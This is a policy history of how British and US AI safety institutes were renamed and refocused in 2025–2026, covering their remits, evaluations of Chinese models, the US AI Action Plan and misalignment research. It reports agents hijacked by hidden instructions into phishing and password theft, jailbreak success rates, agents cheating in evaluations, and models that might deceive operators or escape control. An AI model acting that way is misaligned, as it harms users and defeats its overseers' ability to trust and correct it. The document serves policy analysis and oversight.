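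Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, argued that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, it would leave those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms. *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), published on the legal blog Opinio Juris, describes British policy as having taken a "sharp turn" and stresses that the institute had a broad mandate and more resources than its counterparts abroad. On this account, the narrower remit mattered outside Britain because few other governments had the resources to do the work instead.

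The Center for AI Policy didn't mind the new name but objected to what it took to be the new scope. It compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. The comparison is a good one, but the Center was responding to the press release, and the institute kept its work on faulty and uncontrollable systems.

People who wanted less attention to risk also criticised the change. Bhatti, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid AI adoption, argued in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the government should turn the institute into an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good ways of using the technology. Compared with this proposal, Kyle's decision looks like a defence of the institute's original purpose.

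Kyle's own defence, as he told the conference, was that the institute's staff "are not politicians – nor should they be", so they should not decide what counts as bias or discrimination. This argument has some merit. Suppose a model recommends diplomacy to rich teenagers and history to poorer ones with the same interests. Most people would call that unfair, but they may disagree about whether a model should ignore family background or use it to suggest bursaries. Civil servants who choose one standard and grade companies against it are making a political choice.

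But researchers can measure a difference without deciding what to do about it. The careers study reported how often each group received each recommendation, and ministers or Parliament could have decided how to respond. The institute also makes value judgements in the areas it kept, because studying "unhealthy" emotional dependence or "undesirable" influence requires deciding what is healthy or desirable. Kyle's argument supports a rule against the institute setting standards of fairness. He comes close to such a rule in his written statement, where he says that the institute's work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts as bias. The press release and the letter go further and remove bias as a focus altogether.

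A more practical defence is that a narrow remit protects the institute. The Center for AI Policy observed that some people associated "AI safety" with emotional harm, which it called a "highly partisan issue". An institute that might appear to judge political opinions would make enemies whenever the government changed in London or Washington, and could lose its access to unreleased models. The institute could hope to protect its much larger programmes on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control by giving up a small research programme.

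This argument would be stronger if another public body had taken over the work. Many of the worst cases of algorithmic discrimination have involved ordinary decision software, such as the system the Dutch tax authority used to look for childcare benefit fraud, so an institute specialising in frontier models was never the obvious body to handle all of them. But the government dissolved its separate unit for responsible technology three weeks before it removed bias from the institute's remit.

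## January to June 2025: the US institute becomes a centre for standards and innovation

The British government announced its institute's new name and narrower remit on a single day. In the United States the change took more than four months, from President Trump's first day back in office to a statement by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, on 3 June 2025. For part of that time it was unclear whether the US institute would survive.

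### The repeal of Executive Order 14110

Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on 20 January 2025. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda he cancelled that day in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In the introduction, he criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but doesn't mention AI.

Trump gave his reasons three days later in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). American AI had to be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and the government would aim to strengthen the country's "global AI dominance". He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new aim.

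The repeal ended companies' duty to report on their most powerful models. But as Fortune (2025) pointed out, it did not abolish the US centre, which is part of the standards agency NIST. The centre's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary and did not depend on the reporting rules.

Biden had also given the centre detailed instructions in a national security memorandum, which the White House (2024) published that October. Trump did not cancel the memorandum in January, but he ordered a review of all of Biden's national security memoranda. Parts of Lutnick's June statement follow the memorandum closely, so his staff evidently knew the text.

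### Departures and feared dismissals

Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's director, announced in February that she would step down. None of her staff went to the Paris summit with Vance, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*.

On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently, which would leave the centre "gutted". Fortune put the number at up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees and concluded that the centre was "effectively done for". The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) explains that "probationary" covers new recruits, people who have moved between agencies and even some new managers. They are much easier to fire than other civil servants, and an organisation little more than a year old was bound to have many of them. Frazier's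 *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (2025) warned that the dismissals would weaken the government's expertise and probably delay Trump's own plans for AI.

The cuts were much smaller than people had feared. On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of them from the offices that subsidise American chip factories, according to Axios (2025). None were technical staff. Lutnick may have contributed to this, since he had told senators at his confirmation hearing that NIST had "some of the greatest scientists in the world", but there is no public account of how the government chose whom to fire.

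People outside the government also suggested new work for the centre. In April, Tim Fist proposed to a House committee that NIST set up a national security team for AI, perhaps inside the centre. He conceded that national security wasn't NIST's core mission, but he thought its flexible hiring rules, relatively high pay and technical credibility made it a good place for the team.

### New instructions for research partners

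The centre works with a consortium of outside researchers, who sign a cooperative research agreement with NIST. In March 2025 NIST sent them a new version of the agreement, which Wired described in an article that EMEA Tribune republished as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’ From Powerful Models*. NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and it now asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

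According to the trade magazine B&T, the old agreement had encouraged researchers to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth. NIST also removed work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content comes from, which would have helped people recognise deepfakes. It asked one working group for testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position".

Most of the new language came from Trump's January order, which lists human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as its goals. NIST kept the first two in the sentence that Wired quoted, but left out national security. So the Americans were not replacing safety with security at this stage, and they gave up a defence against misuse when they dropped the work on deepfakes. A month earlier in Munich, Peter Kyle had used a deepfake theft to explain why Britain needed an AI Security Institute.

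Smith (2025), writing in Tech Policy Press, called the new agreement short-sighted and defended the study of bias as science rather than ideology. In *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, Whitford (2025) observed that NIST had long guarded its apolitical reputation and that the directive raised doubts about how it would study powerful models. However, the agreement governed outside partners' work, and the centre's own staff could keep testing models for dangerous capabilities. When NIST relaunched the consortium in 2026, it brought back a group on chemical and biological security.

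### Lutnick's statement

The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security". The trade publication MeriTalk reported that Lutnick had indicated he would not abandon safety concerns, but the statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

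He was suspicious of the word "security" too. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence, he said the centre would make sure that commercial AI remained "secure to our national security standards". A day later, Carvao (2025) called this "somewhat contradictory" and described the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

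Lutnick didn't say which regulations he meant, and the centre had never had the power to regulate anyone. The closest match is the reporting duty in Biden's order, which rested on a national defence law, but Trump had already revoked the order. The charge of censorship is harder to connect with the centre's work. Biden's memorandum had told the centre to consider risks to freedom of expression when it tested models.

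### The six tasks

Lutnick described the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, a role it already had under Biden's memorandum. He then gave it six tasks:

1. To write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help companies develop voluntary standards. This continues earlier work but narrows it. Biden had wanted guidance on safety and trustworthiness as well, including on the use of models to harass or impersonate people.
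2. To make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. The centre had been doing this since 2024. But Biden had specified that it should test models before their release, and Lutnick's list doesn't mention timing.
3. To assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. This is new. Until then the centre had tested models to find out how dangerous they were, and now it would also have to report which country was ahead.
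4. To look for vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The methods are those of ordinary red-teaming, but the choice of targets by nationality is new.
5. To develop and carry out tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. This continues the work of the TRAINS taskforce.
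6. To defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensure that the United States dominates international standards. This is also new, and has the least to do with testing.

The sixth task creates a conflict of interest. If the centre finds a serious flaw in an American model, a European regulator could use the results to argue for the stricter rules that the centre is supposed to oppose. The UK institute's department had a similar problem when it signed a partnership with Anthropic, but it kept the partnership and the testing in different units. Lutnick made the same small organisation responsible for both testing models and opposing such rules.

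Several of the tasks in Biden's memorandum are missing from the list. The most important is testing for "system autonomy", meaning whether a model could carry out malicious acts by itself or automate the development of other dangerous models. Biden had also asked the centre, where appropriate, to examine risks to privacy and civil rights, including discrimination. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm the public, the centre was to pass the finding to the developer and recommend what to do about it. It also had to report to the president at least once a year on its findings and whether the developers' precautions had worked.

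The centre's staff had lost a written order to do the tasks left off the list, which matters when a small organisation has to choose between projects. Leaving those tasks off did not forbid them, and Lutnick did not say that the old instructions no longer applied.

### What counts as a "demonstrable risk"

Lutnick told the centre to focus its security tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", but he didn't define "demonstrable". Biden's memorandum had named the same three risks, along with system autonomy and "other risks as appropriate". The new wording still allows additions, because the three are only examples, but any added risk must now be demonstrable.

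This could mean that testers can observe the danger in an experiment. Cyber risks easily fit that definition, since a tester can give a model vulnerable software and see whether it breaks in. Misalignment would often fit it too, as Apollo Research's insider-trading experiment showed in 2023.

It could also mean that the harm itself has to be a proven threat. Misalignment is hard to include on this reading, because nobody can demonstrate a catastrophic loss of control in advance. But nobody can demonstrate an AI-assisted biological attack in advance either. Testers measure whether a model has useful knowledge about pathogens and infer the danger from that. A standard of proof strict enough to exclude loss of control would therefore also exclude one of Lutnick's own examples.

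The word "capabilities" earlier in the same task is the bigger obstacle to covering misalignment, which concerns what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do. Two models that are equally good at breaking into computers would get the same score on a test of cyber skills alone, even if only one of them would break in after its user had told it not to.

The centre has more freedom to investigate foreign models than American ones. Its fourth task covers "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, so it would have clear instructions to investigate a Chinese model that secretly worked against its users, even if it was hard to tell whether someone had planted the behaviour or it had emerged in training. The centre would have to justify investigating the same behaviour in an American model on other grounds.

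In practice, the centre's researchers have found ways to do this. The centre was renamed for a second time in autumn 2026, and its new NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, features a research post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. Such an agent is pursuing something other than what its developers intended, but it also makes measurements unreliable, and measurement is NIST's traditional business. The page repeats the six tasks almost word for word, replacing "AI" with "SI" and keeping the phrase "demonstrable risks".

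### Bias redefined

Lutnick's six tasks don't mention bias, but the Trump administration was still interested in it. On 23 July 2025, the day the administration published its AI Action Plan, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an order on the language models that federal agencies buy. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies that developers could build into a model. According to NPR's report, carried by Michigan Public (2025), it also counts critical race theory and "transgenderism" as bias and calls such ideas "an existential threat to reliable AI".

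The order limits agencies to models that follow two principles, which the White House budget office (OMB) explained that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first and admits uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it is nonpartisan and its developers have not "intentionally" built political judgements into its answers, though users may still ask for such judgements.

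Under Biden, NIST's partners had looked for models that treated groups of people differently. If a recruitment model had learned from old hiring decisions to rank women below equally qualified men, researchers working under the earlier agreement would have called that bias, whether or not anyone had intended it. The neutrality principle targets deliberate choices, so it would more naturally apply to a developer who adjusted the model to recommend more women. Kyle had argued that British officials should not decide what counts as bias, whereas Trump decided it himself and made his definition a condition of federal contracts.

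The guidance is milder than the order's title suggests. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that agencies must find out whether a model complies, but should avoid making companies disclose sensitive details such as model weights. They should apply the same approach to image and voice tools. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) notes that the order allows exceptions for national security systems. By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) was writing the two principles into its purchasing rules.

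Lutnick promised an end to censorship in June, and seven weeks later Trump signed an order under which agencies would judge AI models by their politics. A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, called the policy "top-down censorship" and a violation of the First Amendment. The policy's defenders can reply that a government may choose what it buys and that companies can still sell other models to everyone else. But federal contracts are valuable, and few developers will want to maintain a separate model for one customer.

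### The first tests of Chinese models

The centre published its first evaluation of Chinese AI on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the Action Plan had asked for such studies. The centre's researchers compared three models from DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some they had built with universities and other agencies.

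They found the largest capability gap in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. They also found that GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, matched DeepSeek's best model at a 35% lower average cost (Axios, *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025).

The security tests used DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528. AI agents based on this model were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

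The researchers also asked politically sensitive questions and counted answers that repeated inaccurate or misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models did this four times as often as the American ones. The rates were fairly low, at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The test measured political bias, a subject the institute's British counterpart had just stopped working on.

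In December the centre published a shorter study of another Chinese model, from the company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes it as the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. The scores were uneven:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 50.5% | 36.7% | 65.6% |
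| Cybench (cyber) | 40.0% | 40.0% | 73.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 56.2% | 54.8% | 63.0% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1% | 86.2% | 91.8% |

Kimi's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points, compared with 7% for its answers in English. A month after its release, Kimi had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same stage.

The main criticism of these studies is that they mix security testing with national competition. Winsome Marketing, a marketing agency, made this complaint about the DeepSeek report. The agency is no authority on AI testing, but the studies partly support its complaint. Price and download figures don't measure whether a model is dangerous. The published findings on Kimi cover its skills, censorship and popularity, but include no test of hijacking or jailbreaks. Neither announcement reports a test of help with biological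 or chemical weapons, two of the three dangers Lutnick had told the centre to focus on.

Lutnick said the DeepSeek report was clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But the report stated that it did not claim any model was superior to another, and that its measurements had "methodological limitations", as MeriTalk reported. The jailbreak figures need particular caution because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get round its safeguards, as NIST acknowledged in a 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2. A better score would therefore have offered little protection against a determined criminal. The hijacking result is more useful because it shows honest users that an attacker could turn their own agent against them.

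The centre's later work suggests that its researchers were willing to report strengths as well as weaknesses in Chinese models. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, they reported that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models but seemed harder to hijack and jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. Politicians still valued the comparisons partly for competitive reasons. A letter from the U.S. Senate (2026) praised the centre for publicly comparing Chinese and American models as part of "our fight to maintain American leadership".

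### Whether the core mission survived

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the change. Its president, Brad Carson, called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He saw it as a sign of bipartisan support and said the remaining challenge was to give the centre enough money and authority. On this view, Lutnick saved the testing programme by dropping the word "safety", which Republicans disliked.

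The centre's history partly supports Carson's claim of continuity. Kelly had already told NIST's advisers in June 2024 that testing would initially focus on capabilities that could threaten national security (*U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). She also argued that safety "breeds trust", which makes people more willing to adopt AI, and that adoption speeds up innovation. But Carson's group wanted Congress and the administration to keep funding the centre, so it had a reason to stress continuity. It even traced NIST's work on frontier AI back to Trump's first term, years before the centre existed.

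The opposite reading is that Lutnick kept the staff and the testing agreements but changed their purpose. Kelly had presented safety as the way to innovation, while Lutnick spoke of freeing innovators from limits. Three of the six tasks he gave the centre concern foreign rivals or foreign regulators, and its most prominent publications over the following months were about China.

Carson's description fits the tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, which the centre could continue with the same partners, but not the work on autonomy. A director who wants to know whether an American model might escape its operators' control can still argue that this is a "demonstrable risk", but Biden's memorandum did not require that argument.

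## July 2025: safety measures in the US AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Howard Lutnick gave the US centre its new name and tasks, the Trump administration published its national AI strategy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by claiming that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance". Most of the plan is about building, using and exporting AI faster, but it also contains seven sets of measures against dangers that the safety institutes had worked on since 2023, including unpredictable model behaviour.

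### Three pillars and a promise to deregulate

The plan has three "pillars". The first is innovation, which covers lighter regulation, support for open-weight models, and wider use of AI by companies, government and the armed forces. The second is infrastructure, mainly data centres, power stations and chip factories, with faster environmental permits for all three. The third is "international diplomacy and security", which covers exports of American AI to allies, tighter export controls on chips, and the testing of frontier models.

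The White House said Biden's executive order had foreshadowed an "onerous regulatory regime" and repeated Vance's argument from Paris that heavy rules favour incumbents. It told agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to limit AI funding for states whose AI laws might make the money less effective. It also ordered a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, had begun under Biden. States could still pass "prudent laws", but the plan doesn't define the term.

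The administration acted quickly on this part of the plan. According to *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, Trump signed an order in December 2025 that set up a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force solely to contest such laws. This matters for safety because Congress had passed no general law on frontier models, so states were the most likely source of binding rules.

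### How often the plan uses the word "safety"

The main text, without the contents page, the opening quotation and the footnotes, uses four key words as follows:

| Word | Uses | What they refer to |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | "Safety-critical" uses of AI |
| Security | About 40 | About half are in the phrase "national security"; several others are in the names of agencies |
| Control or controls | 23 | 19 concern export controls; 4 concern control over AI systems |
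| Alignment | 3 | Chinese models' agreement with Communist Party talking points; job training; allies' export policies |

The count is good evidence that the plan's writers avoided the vocabulary of the AI safety field. Even the single use of "safety" is in the older engineering sense. But a word count can't show what agencies had to do, or why the writers chose their words. A search for "alignment" would miss the plan's section on control research, which begins with the admission that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Many uses of "security" have nothing to do with making AI less dangerous.

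### Seven provisions that serve safety

| Provision | Main recommendations | Who leads | Risk it would reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | A research programme; a "hackathon" in which academics test AI systems | DARPA, with the US centre and the National Science Foundation | Unpredictable behaviour; attacks on models |
| Evaluations ecosystem | Guidelines for agencies that test their own AI; research on measurement; meetings twice a year | NIST, including the US centre | Unreliable AI in government and regulated industries |
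| National security testing | Tests of frontier models with their developers; tests of foreign models for backdoors | The US centre | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; foreign sabotage |
| Secure-by-design AI | Updated military guidance; an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies | The defence department; the director of national intelligence | Poisoned training data and malicious inputs |
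| Incident response | AI added to the standards and playbooks of response teams | NIST; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Damage to essential services when AI fails |
| Information-sharing centre (AI-ISAC) | A channel for warnings about AI threats to infrastructure | The Department of Homeland Security | Attacks on power, water, hospitals and banks |
| DNA synthesis screening | Compulsory use of screened suppliers by federally funded institutions; shared data on suspicious customers | The White House science office, for the data sharing | Engineered pathogens |

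The Wilson Center checked all 103 of the plan's recommendations against public records up to 27 August 2026. It counted seven as complete, 54 as partly carried out and nine as in progress. It could not verify the other 33.

### Research on interpretability, control and robustness

Interpretability research examines a model's internal workings to explain its outputs. Robustness research aims to keep models working properly when they receive unusual or hostile inputs. The plan doesn't define "control". The word has an ordinary engineering sense, but alignment researchers often use it for safeguards that should hold even if a model is misaligned and tries to get round them. On either meaning, this provision comes closer than any other in the plan to research on misalignment.

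The White House gave a military reason for research into how AI models work. If nobody can explain why a model produced an answer, its behavior is hard to predict, which makes the model hard to use "where lives are at stake".

Little of this work is visible a year later. The Wilson Center's review mentions neither the DARPA programme nor the hackathon, and GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* doesn't list them among the most significant initiatives since the plan. The agencies may not have dropped either project, since the status of a third of the recommendations is unknown.

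Work on robustness has produced more visible results. In November 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, with comments open until 18 December. (NIST now uses "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI".) The catalogue is useful because it gives developers and security staff a common vocabulary, but it falls well short of the "breakthroughs" in the title of the plan's section.

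### Testing

The plan treats ordinary reliability and threats to national security in separate sections. In the reliability section, the White House wanted every agency to be able to test AI for its own purposes. It also suggested that regulators should eventually "explore the use of evaluations" when they apply existing law, which is the closest the plan comes to connecting tests with regulation.

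NIST has done much of this work. In July 2026, Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) that the agency would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. In late November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on draft guidance. "Uplift" is the difference between what people can do with an AI system and without it. It is a better measure of danger than a virology quiz, because a model may answer correctly and still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. The National Science Foundation has also funded testbeds for AI in agriculture, transport and disaster response.

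The White House argued for national security testing on the grounds that American companies were ahead, so the dangers in their models were "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries would soon have. This is a good argument for testing American models first. But the three evaluations that the Wilson Center cites as evidence of progress are all of Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The public can therefore follow the testing of rivals' models much more easily than the testing of American ones. Executive Order 14409 has since moved the main test of cyber capabilities into a classified process under the National Security Agency.

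The Wilson Center calls the centre's work "an operating evaluation function" but found no public record of how agencies use the results when they buy AI or protect infrastructure. It adds that the government's auditors found four agencies that were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

### Secure design, incidents and shared warnings

"Secure by design" means building protection into a system from the start instead of adding it after an attack. The White House wanted AI in "safety-critical or homeland security applications" to detect shifts in its own performance and warn of possible attacks. The two specific recommendations were narrower, covering guidance for the military and intelligence agencies.

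NIST has again produced the visible results. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which the National Law Review describes as guidance on new cybersecurity risks and opportunities from AI. It has also drafted guidance on threats to AI data centres, in response to a separate recommendation in the plan. That recommendation called for technical standards that would let the most sensitive data centres withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which would make model weights harder to steal.

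The work on incident response has gone further than the plan required. The White House had asked agencies to prepare for cases in which AI systems "fail". NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026. The resulting report, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". The last of these would include an agent that gets round its instructions, so the work now covers misalignment, which the plan never mentions. Hale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) reports that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices in October for incidents that occur while developers train and test agents. NIST's general guidelines on cyber incidents still need an update.

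The information-sharing centre has made less progress. Sectors such as water, finance and healthcare already have similar centres, through which operators warn each other about threats. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 CISA's Nick Andersen described the AI version as "a pre-decisional memo". Andersen knew of no launch date and worried that the centre might duplicate what companies already had.

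The government then built something similar under another name. In July, the White House launched the Gold Eagle clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409 (WaterISAC, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, 2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks the clearinghouse "mirrors" the AI-ISAC, and it has probably absorbed part of the idea. But finding and patching software flaws is a different job from collecting reports of attacks. In November, the president's AI task force was still discussing how to get infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, 2026). CISA, whose parent department was to run the AI-ISAC, isn't on that task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' warnings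 that CISA's absence could make it harder for the group to work with operators.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Screening protects the public whichever AI model a would-be attacker has used, even if the attacker has stolen the model's weights or removed its safeguards, because the attacker still has to turn the design into a physical molecule.

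The White House wanted to require every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also proposed that suppliers share data, which would help them spot customers whom another company had turned away. The requirement would not cover privately funded buyers, but suppliers might still identify them through shared data.

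This is the strictest of the seven provisions, and it has made the least public progress. A 2024 Biden administration framework already requires researchers with federal life-science funding to use suppliers that attest to screening their orders. The Wilson Center found no new government-wide rules with the enforcement the plan called for, and no data-sharing scheme. It acknowledges that some of the work may be secret, but a rule for universities would probably have to be public.

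### Duties, misalignment and money

None of the seven provisions requires AI developers to do anything. The AGORA database's entry, *2025 AI Action Plan*, classifies the plan as applying mainly to government, and companies take part in the plan's tests as partners. The plan's only condition for frontier developers is ideological neutrality, which Trump's order of the same day required of federal suppliers. A company could meet that condition without checking whether its model helps people make weapons.

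The administration did not stay within these limits. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted foreigners' access to a new Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways to bypass the model's safeguards. *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) says that the plan's emphasis on national security now seems prescient, but that the White House's handling of security problems has departed from the plan and made markets uncertain. An emergency restriction is also a poor substitute for a standing rule, since developers can't prepare for it. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October Senators Cantwell and Rounds were still urging the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing.

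The plan never names misalignment as a threat. Its introduction includes a promise to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", and its passage on interpretability treats unpredictability as an obstacle to using AI models. Like Lutnick's instructions to the US centre, it mentions "malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems, and no agency has the job of looking for American models that deceive their operators. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025), published a week after the plan, criticized it for ignoring how artificial general intelligence and superintelligence would make AI even harder to understand.

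The plan also includes no dollar amounts. It tells agencies to "invest" and "prioritize" but leaves the sums to later budgets. By August 2026, the Wilson Center had listed a $1.9 billion funding opportunity for power lines, a $400 million network of automated laboratories and about $50 million for retraining workers, but it gave no figure for any of the seven safety provisions. Even the new clearinghouse relied on existing funds, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury, which leads it, had not specifically requested funding for it for 2027.

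### Changes to NIST's risk framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, under a law that Congress had passed in 2020. It is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI, organised around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It also lists the qualities of trustworthy AI, including "safe", "secure and resilient", and "fair" with "harmful biases managed".

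The Action Plan told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework to "eliminate references to misinformation ...". NIST had made the same kind of edit to its research agreements in March 2025, but the framework has far more readers. The White House placed the instruction in a section on free speech, whose stated aim is to keep government policy from interfering with freedom of expression.

The edit's effect depends on how NIST interprets it. If its staff delete only passages that use those terms, organisations will still find advice on biased systems, because unfair treatment by a hiring tool is a recognised technical fault whether or not the word "diversity" is used. If they interpret the edit more broadly, they could remove fairness from the list altogether. The White House did not ask NIST to weaken the parts on safety or security. Nor did it want to abandon the subject of fake content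 entirely, as another section suggests turning a NIST project on detecting deepfakes into a formal guideline for courts.

In August 2026, more than a year later, NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* page carried a notice that quoted the instruction and described a revised version as "in progress". The 2023 summary below the notice still included fairness, social responsibility and sustainability.

### Welcome and doubt

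Several people who worked on AI risk were pleased with the plan. Joe O'Brien of IAPS called the provisions on interpretability, control and robustness "great to see", and a colleague praised the proposal for high-security data centres. O'Brien also wanted the government to fund subjects that companies neglect, such as what happens when many AI agents interact. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had welcomed the US centre's new name in June, was more enthusiastic. Its *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* places "a call for major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness research at the heart of the plan. That is a generous reading, since this research gets one short section out of about thirty and no budget. But ARI worried that the rules on "objective" models and the pressure on states would make a largely bipartisan subject partisan.

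Others doubted that the provisions would do much. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which listed interpretability and model behaviour among the government plan's "high-stakes gaps". The plan already has a section on these topics, so the complaint is probably a call for more federal action. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* found it unclear how agencies would carry out many of the recommendations. It also reported that more than 100 civil society groups and academic institutions had signed a rival "People's AI Action Plan" centred on public well-being.

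In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan objected more specifically that the White House had given the National Science Foundation a leading role in research on interpretable AI while "gutting" the agency. The Foundation has since found money for laboratories and testbeds, so Korpan was too pessimistic about its overall capacity. His objection carries more weight on interpretability, where the public record is missing.

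The sceptics' general point also fits what the Wilson Center found across the plan. Agencies did best on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing something, and worse on those that required appropriations or the agreement of outsiders. NIST could write a taxonomy or hold a workshop with its own staff, but the AI-ISAC needed companies to share information that might expose them to lawsuits, and the screening rule needed somebody to enforce it.

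## 2025 and 2026: misalignment research under the security mandates

After a year, there was little public evidence of the US Action Plan's research programme on AI control. In Britain, research on AI control began to expand within weeks of the UK institute's change of name. AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, published on 11 March 2025, advertised jobs on one team that would counter misuse and two that would "counter loss of control".

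The institute's blog posts also suggest that ministers did not steer its researchers away from misalignment. AISI lists about 25 posts from before the renaming, and only one of them, on safety cases, was mainly about loss of control. Of the 70 or so posts between the renaming and late October 2026, roughly a quarter deal with misaligned behaviour, control or oversight. This comparison is limited because the institute was growing and the blog shows only what it chose to publish.

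### The control and alignment teams

The AI Security Institute's research agenda, published in May 2025, divides the work on loss of control among three teams. The Autonomous Systems team studies whether models could get round the controls on them and whether they are inclined to. It uses methods that nuclear and aviation engineers developed to trace how a failure might happen. The control team tries to limit the damage a misaligned model could do. The alignment team looks for ways to stop models from attempting harm.

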